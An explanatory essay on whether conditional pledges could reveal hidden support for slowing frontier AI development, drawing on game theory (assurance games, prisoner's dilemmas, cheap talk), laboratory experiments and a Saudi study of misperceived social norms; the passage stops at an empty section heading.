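# Conditional pledges as a way to reveal hidden support for AI restraint

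## What a conditional pledge is, and two ways it could help

A conditional pledge is a public or registered promise to act if a stated set or number of others do the same. In debates about artificial intelligence, the promised act is usually restraint, which means deliberately slowing, limiting or pausing the development of the most capable AI systems. For example, the heads of two rival AI companies might each privately want to slow down but assume that the other wants to race. Neither will call for slowing down alone, because a chief executive who does so may lose investors and staff, and shows a competitor that it has a chance to pull ahead. Both stay silent, and each takes the other's silence as evidence that the other wants to race. A conditional pledge would let each of them say "I will slow down if you do", which is less risky. Whether saying this would change what the two companies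 do depends on what was holding them back.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published something close to such a pledge in a blog post on June 4, 2026. The post drew wide coverage, including Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Robin Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) quotes the key passage in full. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause for a time if other developers at or near the frontier (the most advanced models of the day) verifiably did so too, and if systems existed for checking that they had. An expectation is weaker than a promise, and nobody had built the checking systems. Anthropic did not pledge to act unilaterally, as PYMNTS noted in *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does*. The protesters whose march Sloan joined that July wanted a plainer conditional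 commitment from the head of every major laboratory.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter differs from a conditional pledge because no signatory promised to do anything if enough others signed. A unilateral pause also differs, because the company acts without waiting for anyone. Lotz (2026) reported a small example on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary whose author adds that no outsider can check either date. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts such steps as voluntary and unilateral,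 but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Governments must agree on common terms before a treaty binds anyone, and those terms would be hard to settle for AI. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes even Anthropic's June proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control, because laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and verify one another. A single actor can issue a conditional pledge in an afternoon, and most such pledges are not legally binding. Those that are binding are called assurance contracts, and they bind signatories only once enough others have signed.

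### How support stays hidden

Private support is what an actor would favour if it could say so without penalty. The idea comes from the economist Timur Kuran, whose 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* separates the preference a person conveys to others from the one they would express without social pressure. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the book's definition of preference falsification: "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. He told Persuasion that a few weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience he would never live to see the great revolution. Such examples can make hidden support sound more common than it is, since they leave out regimes that faced no uprising because they really were popular.

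Falsification is an individual act, whereas pluralistic ignorance is a condition of a group in which most members misjudge what most of the others privately think. Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport introduced the term in 1931, in a study of students at Syracuse University. (Later writers often credit Allport's 1924 textbook, but *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) points out that the phrase does not appear there.) Most of the white fraternity members Katz surveyed had no personal objection to admitting members of racial minorities, yet most consistently voted to keep them out. The students who favoured admission were a majority but believed they were a minority. Psychology Fanatic's *Pluralistic Ignorance* quotes Katz and Allport as writing, "An inaccurate estimate of the 'group opinion' is therefore universally accepted."

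The error in such cases lies in second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe or want. For example, a lecturer asks whether there are any questions. Half the students are lost, but each of them fears asking something stupid, sees no other hand go up, and concludes that everyone else has understood. The students who pretend to understand are falsifying. Their second-order belief that everyone else understands is wrong, and because so many of them share it, the class is in a state of pluralistic ignorance.

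Falsification can also occur without pluralistic ignorance. An office may laugh at the director's jokes even though everyone there knows that nobody finds them funny. The staff would learn nothing from a secret ballot on the jokes. If the heads of AI companies already know that their rivals would like to slow down, and keep quiet for some other reason, they will learn about as little from a count of pledges. Miller also distinguishes being mistaken from being unsure. A group in pluralistic ignorance is confident but wrong about where it stands. A pledge might well also help company heads who have no idea what their rivals want, but the research on misjudged majorities is weaker evidence that it would.

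Silence is hard to break once people take it for the norm. Lütz and Wardil (2024), in *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, built a simulation around this point. They drew groups of 20 from a population of 484 simulated people, and everyone in a group began by doing nothing. Then, one at a time, each person either acted on their own inclination or copied the group. The chance that a copier would act was

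(n / G)^(1 − γ)

where n is the number who have already acted, G is the size of the group, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much pull a small minority has. While n is zero the chance is zero, so nobody can copy their way out of silence and the first voice has to come from someone acting on a private view. After one person in 20 has acted, a copier follows with a probability of about 0.22 if γ is 0.5, and about 0.74 if γ is 0.9. Lütz and Wardil assumed these rules and did not measure them in real groups. Still, the rules show where a conditional pledge would have to do its work. It makes being first cheaper, because the person who goes first has promised nothing that applies while everyone else stays put.

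### Mutual and common knowledge

Showing each person that support exists may not be enough. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Geurts (2024) illustrates the difference with an example in which Betty can tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow by emailing each of them separately or by sending one email to both. Fred and Barney learn the same fact either way, but only the joint email shows each of them that the other has been told.

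Now suppose Fred and Barney run the two AI companies, and Betty, a go-between, has spoken to both in confidence. Each man will slow down only if he expects the other to. Betty privately tells each man that the other favours slowing down. Fred now knows what Barney wants. But for all Fred knows, Barney still thinks Fred wants to race, in which case Barney would not slow down. So Fred does not slow down, and Barney keeps going for the same reason. If Betty instead tells them both in the same room, this particular doubt goes away.

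Announcing something that everybody already knows can change what people do. *Common Knowledge* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with an old puzzle. Several diners have eaten barbecued ribs, and two of them have sauce on their faces, but none can see their own face. Everyone can see at least one dirty face. The cook announces that at least one face is dirty, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped. At the first ring nobody moves. Each messy diner then reasons that the other would have wiped at the first ring if they had seen only clean faces, so their own face must be dirty too. At the second ring both of them wipe. Without the announcement, neither could have worked this out, because neither knew that the other could see a dirty face.

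*Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) treats full common knowledge as an ideal that ordinary human coordination never reaches. It describes the heuristics people use instead, such as gathering a group and having its members declare their willingness face to face.

### The information account and the payoff account

Two accounts explain how a conditional pledge could bring about restraint. On the information account, the pledge reveals support that already exists. It changes each actor's beliefs about the others without changing anyone's interests, and restraint follows because enough actors already wanted it. On the payoff account, revealing support achieves little by itself, and a pledge works only if it removes the disadvantage of restraining alone or the gain from racing while others restrain.

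The case for the payoff account predates game theory. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help to bring in his whole crop, and both know they would do better by helping each other than by working alone, yet neither helps. The farmer whose corn ripens first would gain nothing by returning the help he received, so his neighbour expects no help in return and offers none. In the encyclopedia's version, if Fiona helps and Alan then does not, Fiona gets 0, her worst result, and Alan gets 4, his best. Neither has misjudged what the other wants. A conditional pledge from Alan ("I will help you if you help me") does not solve the problem, because he would gain by breaking it once Fiona had helped him.

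The two accounts are most similar in how they treat the fear of restraining alone. A company head who thinks a rival would follow has less to fear, so a change of belief can partly substitute for a contract. The accounts differ in whether the results of each combination of choices change. If one company slows down while the other races, a published pledge leaves the first as badly off as it would be without one, and only makes that outcome look less likely. An inspection regime or a penalty for racing changes the outcome itself.

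The two accounts imply different results for a public pledge that binds nobody. If the information account is right, publication alone should lead actors who had overestimated their rivals' appetite for racing to revise their view, new signatures should bring in more, and some signatories should begin to slow down before anyone has set up enforcement. The effect should be largest where actors were most wrong about each other, and close to zero where everyone's position was already clear. If the payoff account is right, signatories should keep their training schedules unchanged until somebody adds verification and consequences. Many actors may still sign, because signing requires little of them. A long list of names therefore fits both accounts, so anyone judging a pledge needs to know what the signatories believed about each other beforehand and what they did afterwards.

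*Same Song, New Ticker* recounts how its author dismissed Anthropic's June statement as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will", meaning that at least one rival would always refuse. If the condition covers every rival, this objection to the pledge's direct effect on the race seems right. It also weakens the idea that the pledge reveals hidden support. A signatory who is sure that someone will refuse gives up nothing by signing, so the signature is little evidence of what that signatory wants. Signing is riskier, and therefore more informative, when others might actually reach the pledge's threshold (the number that must restrain before the signatory does).

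Most of those involved describe their position in terms of payoffs. *Pacing the Frontier*, written by employees, says that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. In June, Anthropic worried that a bad actor might use a coordinated slowdown to jump ahead in secret. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, and gives competition as the reason their proposals depend on acting together. This is some evidence for the payoff account, but it does not settle much, because the competitive pressure a chief executive feels is partly a belief about what rivals will do, and that belief may be wrong.

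### Whose support may be hidden

Citizens are the largest group and the least able to observe one another. They infer public opinion from whoever is loudest. Miller cites research in which people around the world underestimated how many others cared about climate change, partly because the media gave so much coverage to people who denied it. Sloan, passing a baseball stadium on the July march, felt sure that the great majority of the fans inside were closer to the protesters' argument than to the companies' aims. He may be right, but he was guessing at their views from outside the stadium. Citizens have no training runs to pause, so a pledge from them could reveal support without changing what any company would lose by stopping.

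Staff at AI labs can refuse work or resign, which gives their pledges some force. Publicly, 1,386 of them have said they want the option of a slower pace, but this doesn't show how many would want a company to use that option now. Staff may also misread each other, as prison guards did in studies that Miller reviews. The guards with the most hardline views tended to appoint themselves spokesmen, and their colleagues came to think guards as a whole were harsher than they were.

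Company heads are few and watch each other closely, so their case looks more like the silent lecture hall than like mass opinion. They also have reasons for silence other than misjudging each other. Huamani and Chan mention the record public offerings that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading towards, and antitrust law is another reason. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such arrangements, warns that a coordinated slowdown can count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, and a conditional pledge addressed to rivals looks a good deal like an offer to make one. On September 12, 2026, after Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed the idea within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. One would expect this if several people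 had been waiting for somebody else to go first, but also if dissent had suddenly become risky after a summer of alarming incidents and some people were feigning support for restraint.

Governments are the hardest case, because a government has no single private preference. Officials in one ministry may favour a limit that the head of government rejects in public, so it is unclear whose view a pledge would reveal. All of them also have reason to be cautious if they fear a rival state. Huamani and Chan describe a White House that did not want the United States to lose its edge over China. An official in Washington or Beijing who privately favoured a joint limit would have to consider how the other government might use the admission.

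## Telling a problem of beliefs from a problem of payoffs

Two tables show where the information account and the payoff account differ. In each, two developers choose at the same time between restraint and racing, meaning carrying on at full speed. The numbers measure how good an outcome is for a developer, counting everything it cares about, such as profit, safety and survival. Each cell lists developer A's payoff first, then developer B's.

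### Two games that differ in one number

In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains, and racing if the other races.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose A thinks B will restrain with probability p. A can then expect:

restraint: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is A's better choice when 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is above 2/3. If A thinks B is 60% likely to show restraint, A expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races even though it likes joint restraint best. If B reasons the same way, both end up with 2. Evidence that B is more likely to show restraint could change A's choice without changing A's preferences.

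The prisoner's dilemma differs in only one payoff. A developer that races while the other restrains gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a lead of a few months would win it most of the market.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing now gives A an expected payoff of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. For restraint to do better, 4p would have to exceed 2 + 3p, so p would have to exceed 2, which is impossible for a probability. Even if A is certain that B will restrain, it gets 5 by racing and only 4 by restraining. Whatever they believe about each other, both race and get 2, although each would prefer the 4 it would get if both restrained.

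Some cases fall in between. If the payoff from racing alone is 3.5, A must be more than 80% sure that B will hold back for restraint to be the better choice. If the payoff is 4, A is indifferent even when certain that B will hold back. The more a developer gains by getting ahead of a rival who has stopped, the less a pledge can achieve by changing beliefs.

### What revealing support can do

Real groups probably contain both kinds of actor. Suppose that 80% of developers have the assurance payoffs and 20% have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, but everyone believes the split is 50–50. Nobody can tell which kind another developer is, and each developer faces one rival, drawn at random.

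Developers with prisoner's dilemma payoffs race whatever they believe. A developer with assurance payoffs thinks there is at most a 50% chance that its rival will restrain, even if every developer like itself does. This is below the 2/3 needed to make restraint the better choice. Restraint would bring it 2 on average and racing 2.5, so it races too. Everybody races, although four in five would have preferred joint restraint and would have kept to it. They see nothing that would correct their mistake, because everybody would also race if the pessimists were right.

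Now suppose a trustworthy count shows that the true share is 80%. If all the developers with assurance payoffs restrain, each can expect 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing. None of them gains by abandoning restraint, so it has become stable.

The count makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing is also still stable. A developer who expects everyone else to keep racing still does best by racing too. Restraint is the better choice only if more than five in six of the developers with assurance payoffs act on them, because 5/6 of 80% is 2/3. So each must believe that the others will respond to the count, which depends partly on what each thinks the others have learned from it.

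Publishing an accurate count can also have no effect, or even weaken restraint. If the true share had been 60%, publishing it would have raised everyone's estimate but changed nobody's behaviour. If everyone had been restraining because they wrongly believed the share was 80%, an accurate figure of 60% would have given them a reason to stop.

### What a binding pledge can do

A binding conditional pledge, or assurance contract, works even when every developer has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Suppose that developers A and B can each sign a pledge to restrain if the other also signs, and that an outside body can check and enforce it. If both sign, both restrain and each gets 4. Otherwise, both race and each gets 2. A gets 2 if it refuses, because B will not restrain unless A signs. If A signs, it gets either 4 or 2, and never the 0 it would get by restraining alone.

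The pledge has removed the two outcomes in which one developer races while the other holds back, so neither can get the 0 it feared or the 5 that tempted it. This effect doesn't depend on A or B learning anything, since it would be the same if they had known each other's payoffs perfectly from the start.

Developers with either set of payoffs do better by signing a binding pledge. A signature therefore shows that a developer prefers joint restraint to a joint race, but not whether it would keep to restraint without enforcement.

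Such a pledge has limits even in theory. If B refuses, A gains nothing by signing, so two developers who each expect the other to refuse may never sign. With three or more developers and a threshold below the full number, a developer that doesn't sign can still gain by racing while the others hold back. But most of the difficulty is in making the pledge binding. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a conditional commitment between states over superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change a state's payoffs when it believes its survival is at stake. They have more hope for verification, which doesn't change the payoffs but lets each side see whether the other has kept its word.

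### Aumann's objection to mere talk

Most pledges about AI are cheap talk, meaning that speakers give up nothing to make them and face no penalty for breaking them. Cheap talk might seem sufficient in an assurance game, since both sides want the same outcome and only need to reassure each other.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that announcing restraint is not enough. A developer that intends to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival races, so it will announce restraint to get the rival to restrain. A developer that intends to restrain will make the same announcement, and the rival therefore learns nothing from it. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate in such a game "conveys no information about what the players will do". *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness, 1998) tests this claim.

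*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) offers two tests that help tell a problem of beliefs from a problem of payoffs. A message is self-committing if the speaker has reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the assurance game, "I will restrain" is self-committing, because a developer that is believed expects its rival to restrain, and then does best by restraining too. The message is not self-signalling because, as Aumann argued, a developer that did not intend to restrain would still want its rival to believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma the message fails both tests, and Farrell and Rabin conclude that the players cannot reach cooperation by talking.

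They accept Aumann's logic for the assurance game, but suspect that talk would still help a good deal. People usually take words at their ordinary meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell had also suggested in 1988 that the value of talk depends heavily on when the speaker decides. If a developer has already chosen to race, its announcement of restraint is worthless. If it speaks before deciding, the announcement may change its own choice, because it now has reason to expect restraint from its rival.

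One of their examples resembles the case of two AI companies. Two firms that dominate a market have been competing normally, and one tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The offer is self-committing, because each firm may do best by keeping its word if any cheating would return both to full competition. But a firm that planned to cheat would also want its rival to cut output, so the offer isn't self-signalling. Antitrust law nevertheless forbids such talk on the suspicion that it works, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments generally support that suspicion. They add that the offer would become self-signalling if a firm that cheated ended up sufficiently worse off than if the two had never stopped competing. A pledge on AI could use this idea by including a penalty for breaking it that exceeds the gain from a short head start.

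### Talk in the laboratory

Several experiments have tested Aumann's objection, but one by Cooper and colleagues (1992), which Charness summarises, does not. Each player could choose a safe option worth 800 whatever the other did, or a cooperative option worth 1,000 if both chose it and nothing to a player who chose it alone. A player who meant to take the safe option got 800 either way, and so had no reason to mislead the other. Without messages, no pair reached the cooperative outcome. When one player could send a message, 53% did, and when both could, 90% did.

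Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) gave players that reason by making the safe option pay 900 if the other player cooperated and 700 if not. Both players sent messages, and 81% of the messages announced cooperation, but only 42% of the choices were cooperative. Even when both players had announced cooperation, only half of the choices were cooperative, against 96% when the same researchers repeated the Cooper game. These results fit Aumann's objection up to a point, but messages still raised the share of cooperative choices from 19% to 42%.

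Charness's own results were much more favourable to talk. His study involved 162 people, mostly students at a university in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with anonymous partners. In the main sessions, one player in each pair marked a written message saying which option they intended to choose before both players chose. Each player got 90 if both cooperated and 70 if both were cautious. If only one cooperated, the cautious player got 80 and the cooperator got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version. In the version with 50, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the partner cooperates with a probability above 2/3, as in the assurance table above. In the version with 0, the threshold is 7/8.

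Senders announced cooperation in 315 of 330 cases and kept their word in 296 of those. Receivers responded by cooperating 297 times. Both players cooperated in 86% of all cases, compared with 19% in sessions without messages, and raising the risk of cooperating alone barely changed the figure.

Two other treatments matter more for designing a pledge. In one, senders had to make their choice before writing the message, and everyone knew this. After a cooperative message, players cooperated only 52% of the time, and the results did not differ significantly from those without messages. In the other, Charness replaced the assurance game with a prisoner's dilemma. Senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, but 90% of all choices were defections.

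So talk can work well in an assurance game, at least when people speak before they decide, but it did very little in a prisoner's dilemma. A pledge should therefore carry more weight if a company makes it before settling its next training schedule than if it has already ordered the chips and announced the date. It is unclear why Charness found so much more cooperation than Clark and colleagues did, since the two studies differed in both who spoke and who took part. Charness himself warns that other groups might not do as well. The players in these experiments could all see a table of everyone's payoffs, but AI developers can't, so a company that hears a rival's pledge has to guess which game the rival is playing.

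### Which game AI developers are in

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the companies whose employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" as being in a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that any lab or country that slows down alone risks defeat. That risk is real, but it exists in the assurance game too, where restraining alone also yields 0. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky complained that company heads who want a slower pace "could just stop", as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. But a chief executive with assurance payoffs wouldn't stop alone either. To tell the games apart, one has to know what a developer would do if its rivals had stopped.

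*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a more formal case for the prisoner's dilemma. ("AGI", or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.) The paper defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down loses security whatever its rival does. This result depends on leaving disaster out of the calculation, on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control a later one. Some leaders may well see it that way, but a leader who expects to lose control of the system within the same few years has different payoffs.

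Katzke and Futerman argue the opposite. They point out that those who want the United States to race assume superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. If that is so, a rival might attack data centres to stop the project, and a state that lost control of such a system would face something stronger than its own army. Both states would then prefer joint restraint to racing alone. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraining alone. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a state if the chance that its rival will restrain is even a little over 11%. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, takes the same side and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) goes further and argues that the race ends with the AI in control,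 so no state would gain by being first.

A report from the research organisation RAND explains why both camps can be right about someone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for misuse, war or loss of control. A country on the normal path whose rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The value of speeding up is then

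G = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If G is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If G is less than c, they are in an assurance game, which the report calls a coordination game.

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so that G is 2. Joint restraint then yields 6. If the shared cost c is 1, racing alone yields 7, and both countries race. If c is 3, racing alone yields only 5. Restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival restrains is above G/c, which is 2/3 when c is 3 and 1/4 when c is 8. So a country that fears disaster more needs less reassurance that its rival will restrain.

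*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster would have to be to give states a reason to pause. It assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. For two equally capable states and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, the paper's formulas give an assurance game once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. If racing carries a 5% risk instead, with a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, the lower threshold rises to about 2.9. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would probably accept figures like these. But the paper is a preprint, two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the model assumes that both states judge the danger alike.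 The paper also describes cases in which the leading state pauses and the one behind races to overtake it, so two rivals in the same race can have different kinds of payoffs.

One might suspect that assurance payoffs require company heads to care about humanity. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that they care only about profit. In their model two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster may strike that ends both firms' profits for good. The outcome depends on how the risk from racing compares with two cutoffs:

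lower cutoff: (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff: (1 − g)α

Here α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the risk is below the lower cutoff, the firms race. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing (staying level with safety research) are stable, as in an assurance game. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still stable but constant racing is not. In one example with a risk between the cutoffs, a firm slightly in the lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down against a rival that always races and 0.3448 if it races too, so it races.

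Both cutoffs fall as safety research speeds up, so faster safety research favours pacing. Secrecy works against pacing, because a firm that can hide its internal progress until it releases a product can build a lead before its rival reacts. If the risk is in the middle range and the delay is long enough, pacing stops being stable even though both firms would earn more by pacing. Hidden progress can therefore turn an assurance game into something like a prisoner's dilemma. A pledge to report internal capabilities promptly would then change the payoffs as well as the beliefs.

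Two other models are less encouraging. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A more destructive war makes each side in the standoff more reluctant to strike first, but waiting in the AGI race does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy. This is a strong argument against restraining alone, because a developer whose rival will carry on faces the same risk either way. It is a much weaker argument against joint restraint, where nobody builds the dangerous system for the time being.

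*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which each player earns 2 per round if both are unsafe and 1 if both are safe. Game theorists call this Deadlock. Over the whole race, joint safety yields 59 and joint unsafe play yields 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so joint safety is better only if the risk of disaster from unsafe play is above about 13%. A developer who thinks the risk is lower than that has no hidden wish for restraint to reveal, and would have no reason to sign a binding pledge.

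Abraham and colleagues also find that, in the repeated version of their model, countries can sometimes cooperate even when the value of getting ahead exceeds the shared cost. For this to happen, the normal path must offer higher payoffs in the meantime than accelerating alone, and AGI must be unlikely to arrive in the next round. As AGI seems closer, those interim payoffs matter less and the final prize matters more.

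Judging by these models, whether the AI race is a problem of beliefs or of payoffs seems to depend on how a particular actor compares the shared danger with the value of a lead, and on what exactly the pledge would restrain. Prisoner's dilemma payoffs are more plausible for the next commercial model, where a few months' lead is worth a lot and the added danger may seem small. Assurance payoffs are easier to believe for systems that could improve themselves beyond human control, at least among people who take that possibility seriously. A leader's estimate of the danger is also partly private, so rivals can be wrong about which game they are in. If two company heads each fear disaster more than the other supposes, their problem may look like one of payoffs when it is one of beliefs.

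### Questions to put to an actor

An analyst who can speak to a company head, an official or a researcher could ask:

- **"If you had to choose between everyone racing and everyone stopping, yourself included, which would you take?"** Someone who prefers the race is in Deadlock, and neither a count of supporters nor a contract will move them.
- **"Suppose your main rivals have stopped, inspectors have confirmed it, and they can't restart for a year. Would you stop too?"** This takes beliefs about rivals out of the question. "Yes" points to assurance payoffs and "no" to a prisoner's dilemma.
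- **"How likely is it that they would hold back if you did, and how likely would it have to be?"** If the first figure is below the second, and rivals' real support is higher than the actor thinks, revealing it could help.
- **"Which would change your plans more, a reliable report of what your rivals privately want or inspectors in their data centres?"** An actor who would slow down on the strength of the report has a problem of beliefs.
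- **"How long could a rival train a much better model before you found out?"** If the answer is many months, a pledge without inspection may fail even among actors who sincerely want restraint.
- **"What have you already decided about your next training run?"** A promise means more if the speaker can still act on it.

Aumann's objection applies to the answers too. An actor with prisoner's dilemma payoffs wants its rivals to think it would stop if they did, so it has a reason to say "yes" to the second question. Confidential interviews reduce that temptation, and evidence that is hard to fake is better still. For example, a sincere company might have negotiated the right to postpone its chip deliveries, or offered to let inspectors into its own sites first. A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence. Katzke and Futerman cite arms control research finding that states often turn down monitoring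 because it would expose too much else about their forces, and a company with trade secrets may refuse for a similar reason.

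## Measuring hidden support, and what happens when it is revealed

Interviews suit a handful of company heads, but to find out whether a larger group is hiding its support, researchers need to measure at least the share of members who privately favour something and the share that members think favour it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) collected both figures in *Misperceived Social Norms*, a study of young married men in Saudi Arabia. By custom a Saudi husband usually has the final word on whether his wife takes a job, and only 4% of the men in their national survey had a wife working outside the home. They asked men whether they supported letting women work outside the home, and how many other men they thought did.

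### How researchers measure private support

The simplest method is an anonymous survey. In the main Saudi experiment, 500 men aged 18 to 35 came to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area, and answered questions on their phones. Every other chair faced backwards so that nobody could read his neighbour's screen. Local staff had the men's names but never saw their answers. The researchers saw the answers but had only the last three digits of each man's phone number. Questions about unemployment insurance and the minimum wage came first, so the survey seemed to be about the labour market in general. In this survey, 87% of the men supported letting women work outside the home.

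Anonymity helps only if people believe their answers are anonymous, and even then some will give the answer they think the researcher wants. It is also hard to achieve in a small group. If only five company heads answer a survey, each may expect the others to work out who said what. The choice of question also matters, because someone can support a right and still have doubts about people using it. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh that largely repeated the Saudi result, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family.

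A list experiment gives people more privacy. Half the sample, chosen at random, sees a list of four unrelated policies, and the other half sees the same four plus the sensitive one. Everybody reports only how many policies they support. If the average is 2.1 for the short list and 2.9 for the long one, about 80% of people support the sensitive policy, but nobody has had to say whether they do. Bursztyn and colleagues used this method in a national online survey of about 1,500 married men. They estimated 80% support, compared with 82% when they asked directly, so the men do not seem to have adjusted their direct answers to please the researchers.

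This cover makes the result much less precise. If people's counts have a standard deviation of 1, two groups of 500 give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for asking all 1,000 people directly. The method is therefore of little use for groups of a few dozen. It also doesn't protect someone who supports everything on the long list, because that person's count reveals their answer.

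Researchers often measure second-order beliefs by paying people for accurate guesses. Each man in the hotel guessed how many of the other 29 supported letting women work outside the home, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. The average guess was 63%, well below the true 87%, and 72% of the men guessed too low, even though the average participant knew 15 of the others. In the national survey, where men guessed about people they had mostly never met, 92% guessed too low.

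Payment gives people a reason to think about their guesses, but it doesn't supply knowledge they lack. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports that guesses bunched around 50% and 25%, as if many people with little to go on had simply picked a round number. A paid guess can also be ambiguous, because someone who thinks his neighbours will lie may give a low figure for how they will answer and a higher one for what they really think. Bursztyn and colleagues checked for this by asking about both, and got almost the same guesses.

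These figures don't by themselves show that people are hiding their views. When someone guesses too low, the people they misjudged may simply never have been asked. In a further Saudi survey, many men reported that they rarely discussed women's work with male friends and relatives. These men badly misjudged other men's views, while those who discussed it often were nearly right. The men may have avoided the subject out of fear, or it may just not have come up. To show preference falsification, a researcher has to compare what people say in public with what they say in private.

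### What the Saudi men did with the true figure

After the men guessed how many people in their session supported letting women work outside the home, Bursztyn and colleagues showed a random half of them the actual number. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with employers. Among the men who saw the number, 32.0% chose the service, compared with 23.5% of those who didn't. For men who had guessed too low or exactly right, the shares were 33.5% with the information and 21.4% without it. For men who had guessed too high, they were 28.2% and 30.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

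The information account predicts this pattern, because the figure should affect only those who had underestimated their neighbours. But the evidence for the pattern is weaker than it looks, because a direct test found no statistically significant difference in the effect between the two groups of men.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men and reached about three-quarters of them. Among those who had seen the true figure, 16.2% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home since the experiment, compared with 5.8% of the others. The share who said their wives had interviewed for one was 5.8% in the informed group and 1.1% in the other. The share whose wives were working outside the home was 9.4% in the informed group and 7.4% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. All these figures come from the husbands' own reports. The researchers say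 it is hard to separate the lasting effect of the corrected belief from the effect of the job service, which more of the informed men had joined.

The figure may have changed the men's own opinions, not just their view of their neighbours. Bursztyn and colleagues can't rule this out because they did not ask for the men's opinions again. But the effect was about as large among men who had supported women working from the start and so did not need persuading.

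Their last experiment measured behaviour more directly. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a one-day job interviewing people, either by phone from home or face to face in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women, chosen at random, first learned that 82% of young married men in the national survey supported letting women work outside the home. About 33% of these women chose the mall job, compared with 18% of the others, and according to the company's records about 26% turned up for it, compared with 15%. This is strong evidence that revealing support can change what people do, at least where the only thing stopping them is what they expect others to think.

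### Misjudgements between rival countries

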